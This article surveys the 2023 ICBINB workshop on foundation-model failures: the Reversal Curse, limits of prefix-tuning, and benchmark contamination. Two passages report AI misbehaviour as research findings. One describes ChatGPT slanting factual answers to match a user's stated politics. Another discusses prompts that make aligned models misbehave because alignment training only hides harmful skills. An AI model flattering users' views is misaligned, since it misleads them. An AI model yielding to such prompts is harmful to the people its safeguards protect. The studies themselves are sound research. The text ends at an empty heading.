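# The ICBINB workshop at NeurIPS 2023: Failure Modes in the Age of Foundation Models

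## The workshop: theme, organisers, talks and proceedings

I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) is a workshop series for negative and surprising results in machine learning. It began in 2020 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's main annual meetings. The 2023 workshop, "Failure Modes in the Age of Foundation Models", was a one-day event held at NeurIPS in New Orleans on 16 December. Its subject was the failures of foundation models, the large pretrained models behind products such as ChatGPT. It was the fourth workshop in the series, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp.

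### Basic terms

A foundation model is a model with billions or trillions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train it on vast amounts of data and then adapt it to many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model trained on text, usually to predict the next token. Tokens are the units of a model's input and output. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but in models that handle images it can also be a code for a patch of an image. Most LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and predict each from those before it.

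This first round of training produces a general model, which people then adapt in two main ways. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, so its effect remains whatever the next user types. In in-context learning, the user puts instructions or worked examples into the prompt (the text the model receives). The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the instructions or examples stay in the prompt.

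Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and public leaderboards rank the models by score. A negative result is a finding that a method or idea did not work as expected. It may concern a new method or an established one that many people rely on. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* gives a famous example about an established method. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues reported that gradients vanish in recurrent neural networks, meaning that the signal for correcting such a network fades as it travels back through a long sequence. According to the same paper, researchers regard negative results about established methods more highly than reports of a new method that failed, and journals and conferences publish them more often.

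### What the series is for

The first workshop, in 2020, was for researchers whose new methods had failed. On its NeurIPS page, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, the organisers describe a researcher with an elegant idea that colleagues admire and the literature supports, but that does not work when implemented. The researcher looks for bugs, redoes the derivations and tries again, without success. The organisers asked such people to present the idea, explain why it should work, and offer a hypothesis about why it does not work in practice.

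They limited that first meeting to probabilistic machine learning, which builds models from explicit assumptions about uncertainty. Work in that area keeps the modelling assumptions, the inference and the checking of the model in separate phases, so a disappointing outcome is easier to criticise step by step. (Foundation models are much less convenient in this respect. A single enormous training run settles most of what they do, and an outsider can rarely repeat it with one thing changed.)

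I Can't Believe It's Not Better, the group behind the workshops, argued early on that a paper about a difficulty is valuable even if the project never overcomes it. Describing an unsolved problem openly may also bring advice from another expert that makes the work succeed. In 2022 the organisers turned to deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers, and asked researchers to submit their own hypotheses that they had refuted by experiment.

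I Can't Believe It's Not Better's *Call for Papers* (2023) described the series' aim as "slow science" that pushes back against "leaderboard-ism", the habit of treating a higher benchmark score as the point of research. On this view, a higher score shows that a method did better on one set of problems but gives little idea why, whereas a careful account of a failure can explain something about the method. The organisers proposed to bring this approach to foundation models, where scores were rising fastest and drawing the most attention.

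### The 2023 theme

The organisers stated the theme on the 2023 workshop's NeurIPS conference page, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)*. They began with three tools that had become popular within the previous year: ChatGPT, which answers in text; Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions; and Segment Anything, which traces the outlines of objects in an image. They cited Bommasani and colleagues (2021) for the idea of a foundation model. They wrote that the excitement about these models might suggest that all the interesting problems were solved and that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, was "just around the corner". They cited Wei and colleagues (2022) and Bubeck and colleagues (2023) for that optimism, and invited papers that would reflect on it coolly and show that many difficult questions were still open.

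The optimism has proved fairly well founded. In 2025 an AI agent matched elite gold medallists at the International Physics Olympiad. The stronger models of late 2026 write software, operate other programs and contribute to scientific discovery, though they still produce false statements. A failure reported at the workshop is therefore primarily a finding about the models of 2023.

The organisers wanted work on three kinds of failure: unexpected failures when applying foundation models in particular domains, problems with safety and explainability (whether people can tell why a model gave the output it did), and the limits of current methods.

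The organisers also asked where foundation models left researchers working on AI for science, recommender systems, Bayesian methods or bioinformatics, and which important problems large models trained on large amounts of data would not solve. They wanted to know when foundation models would disrupt a part of the field and when they would merely complement it. Submissions could also report negative findings that involved no foundation model, and the organisers encouraged researchers to discuss what those findings meant now that foundation models were changing the field.

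One poster, *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, addressed the talk of general intelligence in LLMs, nearly all of which use a neural network design called the transformer. Yang Chen, Yitao Liang and Zhouchen Lin treated an LLM as a circuit and studied which computations a circuit of its size can carry out. They showed that a model whose size grows polynomially with a number n cannot perform all the basic operators on inputs whose length is polynomial in log n, a much smaller quantity. If the model also has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, it cannot faithfully execute every prompt of complexity n. But it can memorise a number of instances that grows polynomially with n, and they offered this as a partial explanation of why LLMs do so well in practice despite these limits.

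How much this bears on the optimism is debatable. The bounds show how requirements grow and rule out a model that can do everything, but they do not identify any task of ordinary size that a given model will fail. A machine could fall short of being a universal circuit and still do most of what people want from it.

### Organisers, review and awards

NeurIPS lists seven organisers: Estefany Kelly Buchanan, Fan Feng, Andreas Kriegler, Ian Mason, Tobias Uelwer, Yubin Xie and Rui Yang. *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2023), published in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a series for conference and workshop papers, lists thirteen editors. They are the same seven and Javier Antorán, Arno Blaas, Vincent Fortuin, Sahra Ghalebikesabi, David Rohde and Francisco J. R. Ruiz. All of the additional six except Fortuin had edited the 2022 volume, and Ruiz had helped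 to organise the first workshop in 2020, so the longer list partly reflects the continuing group behind the workshop series.

Authors had until 1 October 2023 to submit, by the call that I Can't Believe It's Not Better (2023) sent to a research mailing list. Papers were short, 4 to 6 pages without references, and anonymous. Authors could add appendices of any length, but reviewers did not have to take them into account. The reviewers judged five things:

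- clarity of writing
- rigour and transparency in the scientific method
- novelty and significance of the insights
- quality of the discussion of limitations
- reproducibility of the results

The five criteria do not include improvement over earlier methods, so a paper could do well on all of them without beating any earlier score. It would lose marks for hiding its weaknesses.

Authors chose between two tracks. Selected papers in the archival track appeared in a special PMLR volume and counted as formal publications. The non-archival track was for preliminary findings that would later go through full review elsewhere. Reviewers nominated papers for the volume, the talks and two awards: the Entropic Award for the most surprising negative result and the Didactic Award for the best-explained paper.

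Both awards go back to the 2020 workshop. I Can't Believe It's Not Better lists Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh's *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* among that year's Entropic winners. Surprisingly, even a perfect model of how likely each data point is may not identify the abnormal ones. In 2023 the awards came at the end of the day, during *Closing Remarks (Awards and outlook)*, in which Xie (2023) thanked the participants.

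The 2023 Didactic Award went to *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* by Canyu Chen and Kai Shu. They sorted LLM-generated misinformation into types, tested ways someone might produce it, and compared it with human-written misinformation. When the two had the same meaning, the LLM's version could be harder for both human readers and automatic detectors to detect. Chen and Shu took this as a sign that LLM-generated misinformation can be more deceptive in style and might do more harm. Their evidence supports the first inference more directly than the second, since harm also depends on how many people see a false story and whether they act on it.

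### The accepted papers

The NeurIPS page lists 36 distinct papers, counting those that appear as both a talk and a poster only once. The organisers gave three of them ten-minute contributed talks and six of them five-minute spotlights. The other 27 were posters only.

The three contributed talks all dealt with LLMs. Lukas Berglund and colleagues presented the Reversal Curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to recall A when asked about B. Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi gave a theory of what prompting and prefix-tuning can and cannot do. Prefix-tuning adapts a model by training vectors placed before the input at each layer, without changing the model's weights. Manley Roberts and colleagues looked for data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test problems or their solutions.

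Only ten of the 36 papers, four spotlights and six posters, are in PMLR volume 239. The volume has none of the three contributed talks, which got the longest slots. This is understandable, because the non-archival track let authors present a result in New Orleans and still submit it to a larger venue. The volume does include some of the bluntest negative results, such as an evaluation of VeLO by Fady Rezk and colleagues. VeLO is a learned optimiser, a neural network that trains other neural networks, and its own training had taken 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

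Several papers addressed the request for failures of safety. Tomo Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation and then asked factual questions about presidential candidates, US senators and news organisations. The answers tended to be more positive about figures and outlets that shared the user's stated leaning, and some included or omitted particular facts depending on the affiliation. Lazovich warned of filter bubbles, in which people mostly meet what they already believe, and of growing hostility between political camps. The experiment showed that the answers differed but did not test their effect on readers, for which Lazovich relied on the history of search engines and social media.

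Adhithya Prakash Saravanan and colleagues used synthetic images to test Stable Diffusion for social bias when it edits existing images and when it works as a classifier. Earlier studies had mostly looked at the images such models generate from scratch. The team found significant biases in both editing and classification, including biases tied to combinations of attributes such as gender and race.

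Haoqiang Kang and Xiao-Yang Liu found that LLMs did badly in finance. When asked to explain financial terms and give historical stock prices, the models showed serious hallucination, producing false statements as if they were facts. Kang and Liu also tried two remedies. One fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the other has the model write a query that a separate program runs. The query seems the natural choice for a stock price, since the exact figure is already in a database.

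A few papers had little to do with foundation models and were closer in spirit to the earlier workshops in the series. Weiting Tan, Chu-Cheng Lin and Jason Eisner worked on finite-state transducers, a traditional tool for turning one string of symbols into another. They wanted to infer the hidden alignment between a given input and output, and trained three models to do it. The newest and most sophisticated model, which considers the graph of possible future paths, performed worse than the simpler ones except on an artificial task that they had built to confuse those models. This is close to the predicament that the organisers had described in 2020. The artificial task makes the failure more informative because it suggests that the idea works as designed but is seldom needed for real data.

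Neural networks that learn to carry out graph algorithms had done well, but mostly on Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which chance alone decides which points are linked. Dobrik Georgiev and colleagues tried a leading model on other kinds of graph and concluded that researchers had relied too heavily on Erdős–Rényi graphs to judge whether a model generalises.

### The invited talks and the panel

Five researchers gave half-hour invited talks. Anna Ivanova, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, spoke about the speculation that LLMs had become "thinking machines" because they write coherent, grammatical paragraphs. She distinguished formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. The distinction comes from human neuroscience, where the two rely on different cognitive mechanisms. If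 people can have one without the other, fluent text is weak evidence that a model reasons well.

Ivanova argued that learning to predict words in context had been enough for LLMs to nearly master formal competence, such as English grammar. She said pretrained models still lagged in many aspects of functional competence, such as arithmetic, so engineers had turned to specialised fine-tuning or connected the LLM to external modules. She also discussed ways of probing general world knowledge, which fitted less neatly into the division between formal and functional competence.

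Her claim was about what models can do after pretraining alone. Later models that calculate well because of further training or outside tools do not refute it, since those are the remedies she described. They do make her claim less useful as a guide to what a finished product can do.

Wilfried Wöber, of the University of Applied Sciences Technikum Wien in Vienna, also addressed the gap between good results and real understanding. He discussed morphometrics, the measurement of animals' visible form, which biologists use, among other things, to study how human activity affects biodiversity. Traditional methods start from structures that biologists have proposed as diagnostic, whereas machine-learning models extract their own features from large image collections, with no biological reason behind them. Wöber showed experiments in which highly accurate models had no coherent biological interpretation.

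This matters because the accuracy may depend on something other than the animal. Yoonho Lee and colleagues, in a poster at the same workshop, mentioned a bird classifier that relies on the background of the picture. Their system, Clarify, lets a person describe such an error in a few words, such as "water background", and then reweights the training data or gathers more. They used it to find 31 previously unknown misleading correlations in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Accuracy on the affected minority of images rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, so the model still got most of them wrong.

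Aaron Schein of the University of Chicago, one of the organisers of the 2020 workshop, reported an unexpected success. Social scientists want to place legislators and texts on a scale of political ideology, a concept that is hard to define exactly. Schein asked an LLM to score them. He called this methodologically "dumb" and said that by classical principles of measurement it shouldn't "work", but the scores agreed closely with established methods and with the researchers' own judgement.

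Part of that agreement could be recall, because an LLM's training data probably contains a great deal about well-known politicians, perhaps including published ideology scores. Another concern is that, in Lazovich's experiment, a model's statements about politicians changed with the politics of the person asking. Neither point shows that the method fails. Obscure legislators and newly written texts would be a harder test than famous names.

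Vianney Perchet of ENSAE Paris gave a short introduction to active learning and its potential benefits and pitfalls in large and combinatorial models. An active learning algorithm builds its training set step by step. It skips examples that the current model very probably gets right already and concentrates on regions where the model is uncertain, in the hope of learning faster.

David Krueger, of the University of Cambridge and the UK's Frontier AI Task Force, spoke on "Limitations of Fine-Tuning for Aligning LLMs". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The programme has no abstract for this talk.

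Krueger and Schein then joined Christoph Lampert of ISTA, a research institute in Austria, and Tatiana Likhomanenko of Apple for a fifty-minute panel discussion. Naomi Saphra moderated.

The series has since run at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025 and April 2026. NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)* (2026) announces the next edition, "Failure Modes of AI in Biology", for 11 December 2026.

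## What fine-tuning and prompting fail to teach a model

Two of the three contributed talks covered fine-tuning and prompting, the two main ways of adapting a model, and described roughly opposite weaknesses. Fine-tuning can store a new fact in a model's weights, but the model may recall it only in the order in which training presented it. Prompting lets a model use a fact in either order, but it may not be able to teach a skill that training left out. In both cases, the workshop abstract made a stronger claim than the final paper.

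### The Reversal Curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that has learned "A is B" can recall A when asked about B. The researchers needed facts that could not already be in any model's training data, so they had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a unique description, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time".

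They made three subsets of 30 facts each, with 30 paraphrases of every fact. In the first subset the name always came before the description, and in the second the description always came first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, with 30 paraphrases per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents across the three subsets. The third subset was meant to help the models, which could learn from it that such facts tend to appear in both orders.

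The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents and then questioned it in wordings that it had not seen in training. The largest version, GPT-3-175B, got these scores:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring, which required an exact match, and a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

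A model could score zero and still have learned something, if fine-tuning made the right name more likely but not the most likely. So the team compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the dataset in twelve fine-tuned models (four sizes, three training runs each), and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, so a bigger test seems unlikely to have found a weak effect.

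It also did not help to vary the training settings, switch to Meta's Llama-7b, enlarge the dataset to 40,000 documents or replace ordinary fine-tuning with learned prompt vectors. The same effect appeared with instructions. Llama-1 models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" got more than 80% of held-out questions right, but models trained on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" got less than 7%.

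The team then looked for the effect in facts that a model had learned in its original training. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it to name each parent's child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son.

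The 33% is generous because the team gave GPT-4 ten tries and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. They allowed repeated tries because the question was about any child of the parent, so a sibling of the celebrity was also a correct answer. A chart in the same paper shows 28% for GPT-4, apparently the average over single answers.

Berglund and colleagues call any conclusions from this test "somewhat tentative" because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. They suspected that it had few sentences in which the parent comes first. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it to avoid revealing personal information, which could make it reluctant to discuss a celebrity's mother. Llama-1 models without such training had the same gap, so reluctance is probably not the main cause. The test also used only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent,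 so some gap would appear even if both questions were equally hard. I would put much more weight on the test with invented celebrities.

GPT-3 could make the reverse inference when the fact was in its prompt, but not when it had only been trained on the fact. When the team put a statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples of reversal, every size of the model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one.

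In the workshop abstract, Berglund and colleagues wrote that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". They dropped that phrase from the final abstract and added that models can deduce the reverse when the original fact appears in context. The body of the final paper keeps logical deduction as one way to view the result but calls it a simplification, because LLMs learn to predict what people would write, so a model might have inferred the reversed fact without producing it. The narrower claim is that these models miss a pattern in text. People often state a fact in both orders, so training on one order should make the other more likely, but in these models it did not.

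### Causes and remedies

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation based on the training objective. When a model trains on "A is B", the correction to its weights depends on how well it predicted B from A. That correction may attach information about B to the model's representation of A, but it doesn't reward predicting A from B. They also cite independent evidence from Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the opposite order.

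Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation more directly by comparing next-token training with masking, in which a model restores hidden words using the words on both sides. On the invented celebrities, next-token training of Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, still gave close to 0% on reversals. Training a version of Gemma on masked sentences followed by the full ones gave 45.0%, and BERT-Large, an older model built for masking, reached 86.4%. The two models differ in size and design, so these figures don't show which kind of masking is better.

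When A was no longer masked, neither model ever had to predict it from B, and reversal accuracy fell to 0% in both. This strongly supports the idea that, for the reversal to work, the training objective has to include predicting A at some point.

They also examined the models' internal representations and found little sign that a fact and its reverse shared one. The two representations were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts. They concluded that the models probably store the two directions separately, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link. If they are right, a model trained with masking learns two facts where a person would learn one.

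Another remedy is to add reversed text to the training data. This can work, but Coda-Forno and colleagues note that it may distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with training text to generate rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, then added the output to the fine-tuning data.

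They tested this on the invented celebrities by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between the right name and three wrong ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, regardless of the question. It scored close to the maximum with the whole dataset in its prompt, and about as well after fine-tuning on the enlarged data. Prompting had a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in a test that compared nonsense words.

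Ordinary fine-tuning did produce some reversals, at a rate above chance, in another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, which used a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up words for the animals, objects and properties in it. They suggest that related statements can help. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" partly from "eagles have wings". The invented celebrities had no related statements of this kind, so they are close to a worst case.

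Some statements can't be reversed. For example, "A dog is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a dog. A model that swapped the two terms in every statement would avoid the reversal curse but get many other things wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task by a relation and its proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of".

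Another approach keeps next-token prediction and changes only the data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on their own data recipe. The model got 50% of reversals right, against almost none after training on the forward facts alone. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse under this recipe. This result counts against the view, common in earlier research, that the failure is an inherent limit of autoregressive models.

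Diffusion language models abandon the left-to-right order altogether. They start from hidden or corrupted tokens and restore the text over several rounds, using the context on both sides. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) compares one of them, LLaDA, with two autoregressive models on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. The models had to supply either the next line or the previous one, without extra training:

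| Model | Previous line | Next line |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 42.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 82.7 |

LLaDA did best at giving the previous line of a poem, beating GPT-4o by 8.1 points, but it lost to GPT-4o by 33.9 points on the next line. Its own two scores are close together mainly because its next-line score is so low. People also find it hard to recite a poem backwards, so a gap between the two scores is less surprising than a complete failure to name a film's director.

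*DiffER* (2026) reports that diffusion models also lose accuracy, from a baseline of 92% on a controlled set of facts, when questions are paraphrased or reverse the direction of the training data. About 27% of the errors came from the models handling multi-token names in fragments. The paper concludes that the training method and the data have to change along with the architecture.

The effect was still present in 2026 for plain next-token fine-tuning on isolated facts, at least in the fairly small models that researchers tested. How much it matters in everyday use is less clear. Berglund and colleagues point out that large training sets probably contain most useful facts in several orders, which would hide it. The problem should appear with rarely mentioned facts, but users can often avoid it by putting the relevant document in the prompt.

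### What a prefix can change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) asked in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* what a model can learn when its weights stay fixed. They considered ordinary prompts, soft prompts and prefixes. Soft prompts use learned vectors instead of tokens, but only at the model's input. A prefix can imitate any soft prompt, and a soft prompt can imitate any ordinary prompt, so neither kind of prompt can do anything a prefix cannot.

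Learned vectors do produce more distinct completions than tokens. The team tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single learned vector, they found at least 46,812.

The limit comes from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. At each position, an attention layer gives every visible position a positive score, then divides each score by the total to get weights that add up to 1. It outputs the weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions.

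If a position attends to two words with scores of 3 and 2, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding one prefix vector with a score of 1.25 raises the total score from 5 to 6.25, and the prefix gets a weight of 0.2. The words keep their scores, so their weights fall to 3/6.25 = 0.48 and 2/6.25 = 0.32. Both weights have shrunk by a fifth, so the ratio between them is still 1.5.

The same holds for any number of words. If the prefix takes a share *a* of the attention, every other weight becomes (1 − *a*) times what it was, and therefore:

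new output = (1 − *a*) × old output + *a* × *v*

Here *v* is the vector that the layer computes from the prefix. It is the same for every text, and the text affects only the size of *a*. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves, for example from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.9, which no prefix in that layer can do.

A longer prefix supplies several fixed vectors, and their mixture could in principle vary with the input. But Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the prefix in nearly the same way for every input, so the extra capacity went largely unused.

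So far this covers only a single layer. In a deep model, the first layer's altered output is the second layer's input, so a prefix can change what the second layer attends to. The team worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. The score between two positions in the second layer then has four parts: a constant, a separate part for each position, and a scaled-down version of the original score. Roughly, the prefix can make a word more or less prominent, but it cannot create a new preference for particular pairs of words. Real models have other components between the attention layers that can turn a simple shift into something more complicated, so the derivation does not prove that prefix-tuning a deep model must fail at a new task.

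The team tested this on small transformers. They trained a single-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-vector prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not change that.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. The team trained another model on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. When not told which task to do, the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

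A prefix could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of twelve vectors reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, a combination the model had never seen as a single task. Such a prefix reached only 1% on a truly new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. Having too few trainable values was not the obstacle. In a four-layer model, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small update to the weights, reached 92% on the counting task with the same number of trainable values as a prefix that scored 0%.

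*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 382 adaptation methods, draws a related distinction. LoRA changes a model's weights, whereas a prefix leaves them unchanged and extends the network.

The experiments fit the theory well, but they used toy problems, and the team left open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. They softened their wording accordingly. The abstract in the NeurIPS programme called soft prompting and prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning" and unable to learn tasks that need new attention patterns, while the final version called them "potentially less expressive" and said they "may not be able to" learn such tasks.

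### Later results on the power of prompting

Four months after the first version of that paper, the same three researchers published a result that seems to contradict it. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any desired accuracy, if the prefix is long enough. For functions that map whole sequences to whole sequences, a transformer needs only two more attention layers than the sequence has positions.

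The construction works like a lookup table with smooth transitions. Each prefix vector marks a point on the sphere and carries the value the function should have there. An input attends mostly to the nearest points, so the output is close to their values. In the formula above, the special weights push *a* almost to 1, so the old output nearly disappears. A long prefix provides enough different vectors for the mixture to vary with the input. The ratios between the content words don't have to change, so both results can be true.

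This shows what is possible with weights built for the purpose, which the paper describes as highly unlikely in a model trained on real data. The prefix may also have to be enormous. In the lowest dimension the theorem covers, the bound on the prefix's length grows with the 378th power of the precision, compared with about the 8th power for the number of weights in ordinary training. A tighter bound may exist. The paper's guess is that in real models, a prompt changes how the model processes individual tokens, while the mixing of information between tokens follows patterns from pretraining.

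Other theoretical work also finds that prompts can be very powerful in specially constructed models. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Petrov's (2025) thesis, *Universal in-context approximation*, extends the universality result to recurrent networks, which read text step by step and have no attention. It concludes that in-context learning can in principle be as expressive as retraining the whole model.

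The tasks a prompt can get an existing model to do depend on the model's pretraining. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained model as a predictor that starts with expectations from its training tasks and updates them as it reads the prompt. A prompt can steer such a predictor towards some tasks, but others require changing its weights. This agrees with the sorting and counting experiments, and the argument does not depend on the details of attention.

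*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes that the attention limit is what makes prefix-tuning perform badly in practice. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of LLMs significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more, but the results were still poor. This need not conflict with the derivation, because a prefix that takes a large share of attention changes the overall pattern even if the ratios stay the same, and prefixes in lower layers can change the ratios in higher ones. But the findings do suggest another difficulty, that *a* is hard to get right. If *a* is large, the layer loses much of what it had computed from the text. If the text is long compared with the prefix, *a* is small and the prefix has little effect.

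The theory also bears on the limits of fine-tuning for alignment, the topic of Krueger's invited talk. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues reasoned that if prompts mainly bring out skills a model already has, then a prompt that makes an aligned model misbehave shows that alignment training hid the harmful skills without removing them. This is plausible even without the theorem, since pretraining data contains plenty of harmful text. Their 2024 result led them to worry more broadly that it may be impossible to make a transformer behave well under every prompt, though they did not know whether this applies to real models.

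## Tests and confidence scores that mislead evaluators

The remaining contributed talk was about the scores researchers use to judge models. A model may score well because it has already seen the questions, or because the wrong answers are easy to spot. In both cases the evaluator overestimates its ability. Several other papers at the workshop dealt with a model's confidence in its answers, which can also mislead evaluators.

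### Training cutoffs as a natural experiment

Most public benchmarks are on the internet, which also supplies much of the training data for LLMs. To measure how much this overlap inflates scores, a researcher would ideally train one model with the test problems and another without them. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4, and OpenAI keeps the model's training data secret. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, contains a marker so that developers can exclude it from training, but BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

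Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, used the training cutoff instead. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had probably seen problems published before their shared cutoff of September 2021 and probably not seen later ones. This makes the cutoff a natural experiment, because it sorts the problems into two groups roughly as an experimenter would. The split is imperfect because GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data.

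The method needs a source that has published problems steadily for years. The team chose two websites, Codeforces, which hosts programming contests, and Project Euler, which sets mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Codeforces provided 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and Project Euler provided 765 and 72. On Codeforces the models wrote code, and the pass rate was the share of test cases it passed. On Project Euler the models had to give the answer itself.

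A drop in the pass rate after September 2021 could come from contamination of the older problems or from the newer problems being harder. So the team also counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A widely copied problem is more likely to be in the training data, perhaps several times and with solutions. If memorization helps a model, it should do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before the cutoff.

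They fitted this regression:

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

The multiplication lets difficulty and GitHub presence have different effects before and after the cutoff. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of passing a test case divided by the chance of failing it. A ratio of 1 means no effect. On Codeforces the ratios were:

| Model and period | GitHub presence | Difficulty |
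|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before cutoff | 1.045 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4, after cutoff | 1.000 | 0.204 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, before cutoff | 1.025 | 0.115 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, after cutoff | 1.014 | 0.228 |

Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of GitHub presence was associated with 4.5% higher odds of GPT-4 passing. The effect is small, since it would raise a 50% pass rate to about 51.1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.039 to 1.051) is clearly above 1. After the cutoff, the effect disappeared.

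On Project Euler, the ratio for GPT-4 was 1.478 before the cutoff. Neither model solved any of the 72 later problems, so the regression could not find an effect for them. I find the earlier successes more telling than the regression because the models had to state a number that people normally need a program to compute, which suggests they remembered it.

### Are newer problems just harder?

The regression compares problems with similar difficulty ratings, so a general rise in difficulty should not produce this pattern by itself unless the later problems were so hard that the model failed nearly all of them, as happened on Project Euler. After the cutoff, the models still did worse on harder Codeforces problems, as human programmers do, which suggests that the models were not merely reciting solutions.

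But the problems also changed in ways that a difficulty rating does not capture. The median input of a public test case on Codeforces grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. A problem's presence on GitHub also had no effect on whether a model could reproduce the problem's title, although one might expect an effect from simple memorisation. Roberts and colleagues accept that some unmeasured factor may have influenced both exposure and performance.

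Roberts, Thakur and colleagues later became more cautious about GPT-3.5-Turbo. In 2023 they had called both it and GPT-4 likely contaminated. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024) set three conditions for a definite finding of contamination: a positive link with GitHub presence before the cutoff, no link after it, and a statistically significant difference between the two. On Codeforces, GPT-4 met all three conditions, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did not meet the third, so they drew no conclusion about it.

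Comparing models with different cutoffs is a better test of the rival explanation. If problems became harder at some date, every model should get worse at that date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) examines 1,055 dated problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a significant break at their own cutoff and none at the other cutoffs tested, which difficulty alone can't easily explain.

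In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but showed no clear drop on the reworded versions. If the later problems were simply harder, the drop should have remained, unless o4-mini happened to simplify them. More likely, familiar wording had helped the models with the older problems.

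This also means that a benchmark without a drop may still be contaminated. The same team took a small sample of 40 scientific papers from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers to questions about them. For fill-in-the-blank questions taken from a paper's abstract, that paper ranked first 77.5% of the time. For questions that an LLM had written about the same papers, the source paper ranked first only 17.5% of the time.

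### Live benchmarks and the decline of SWE-bench Verified

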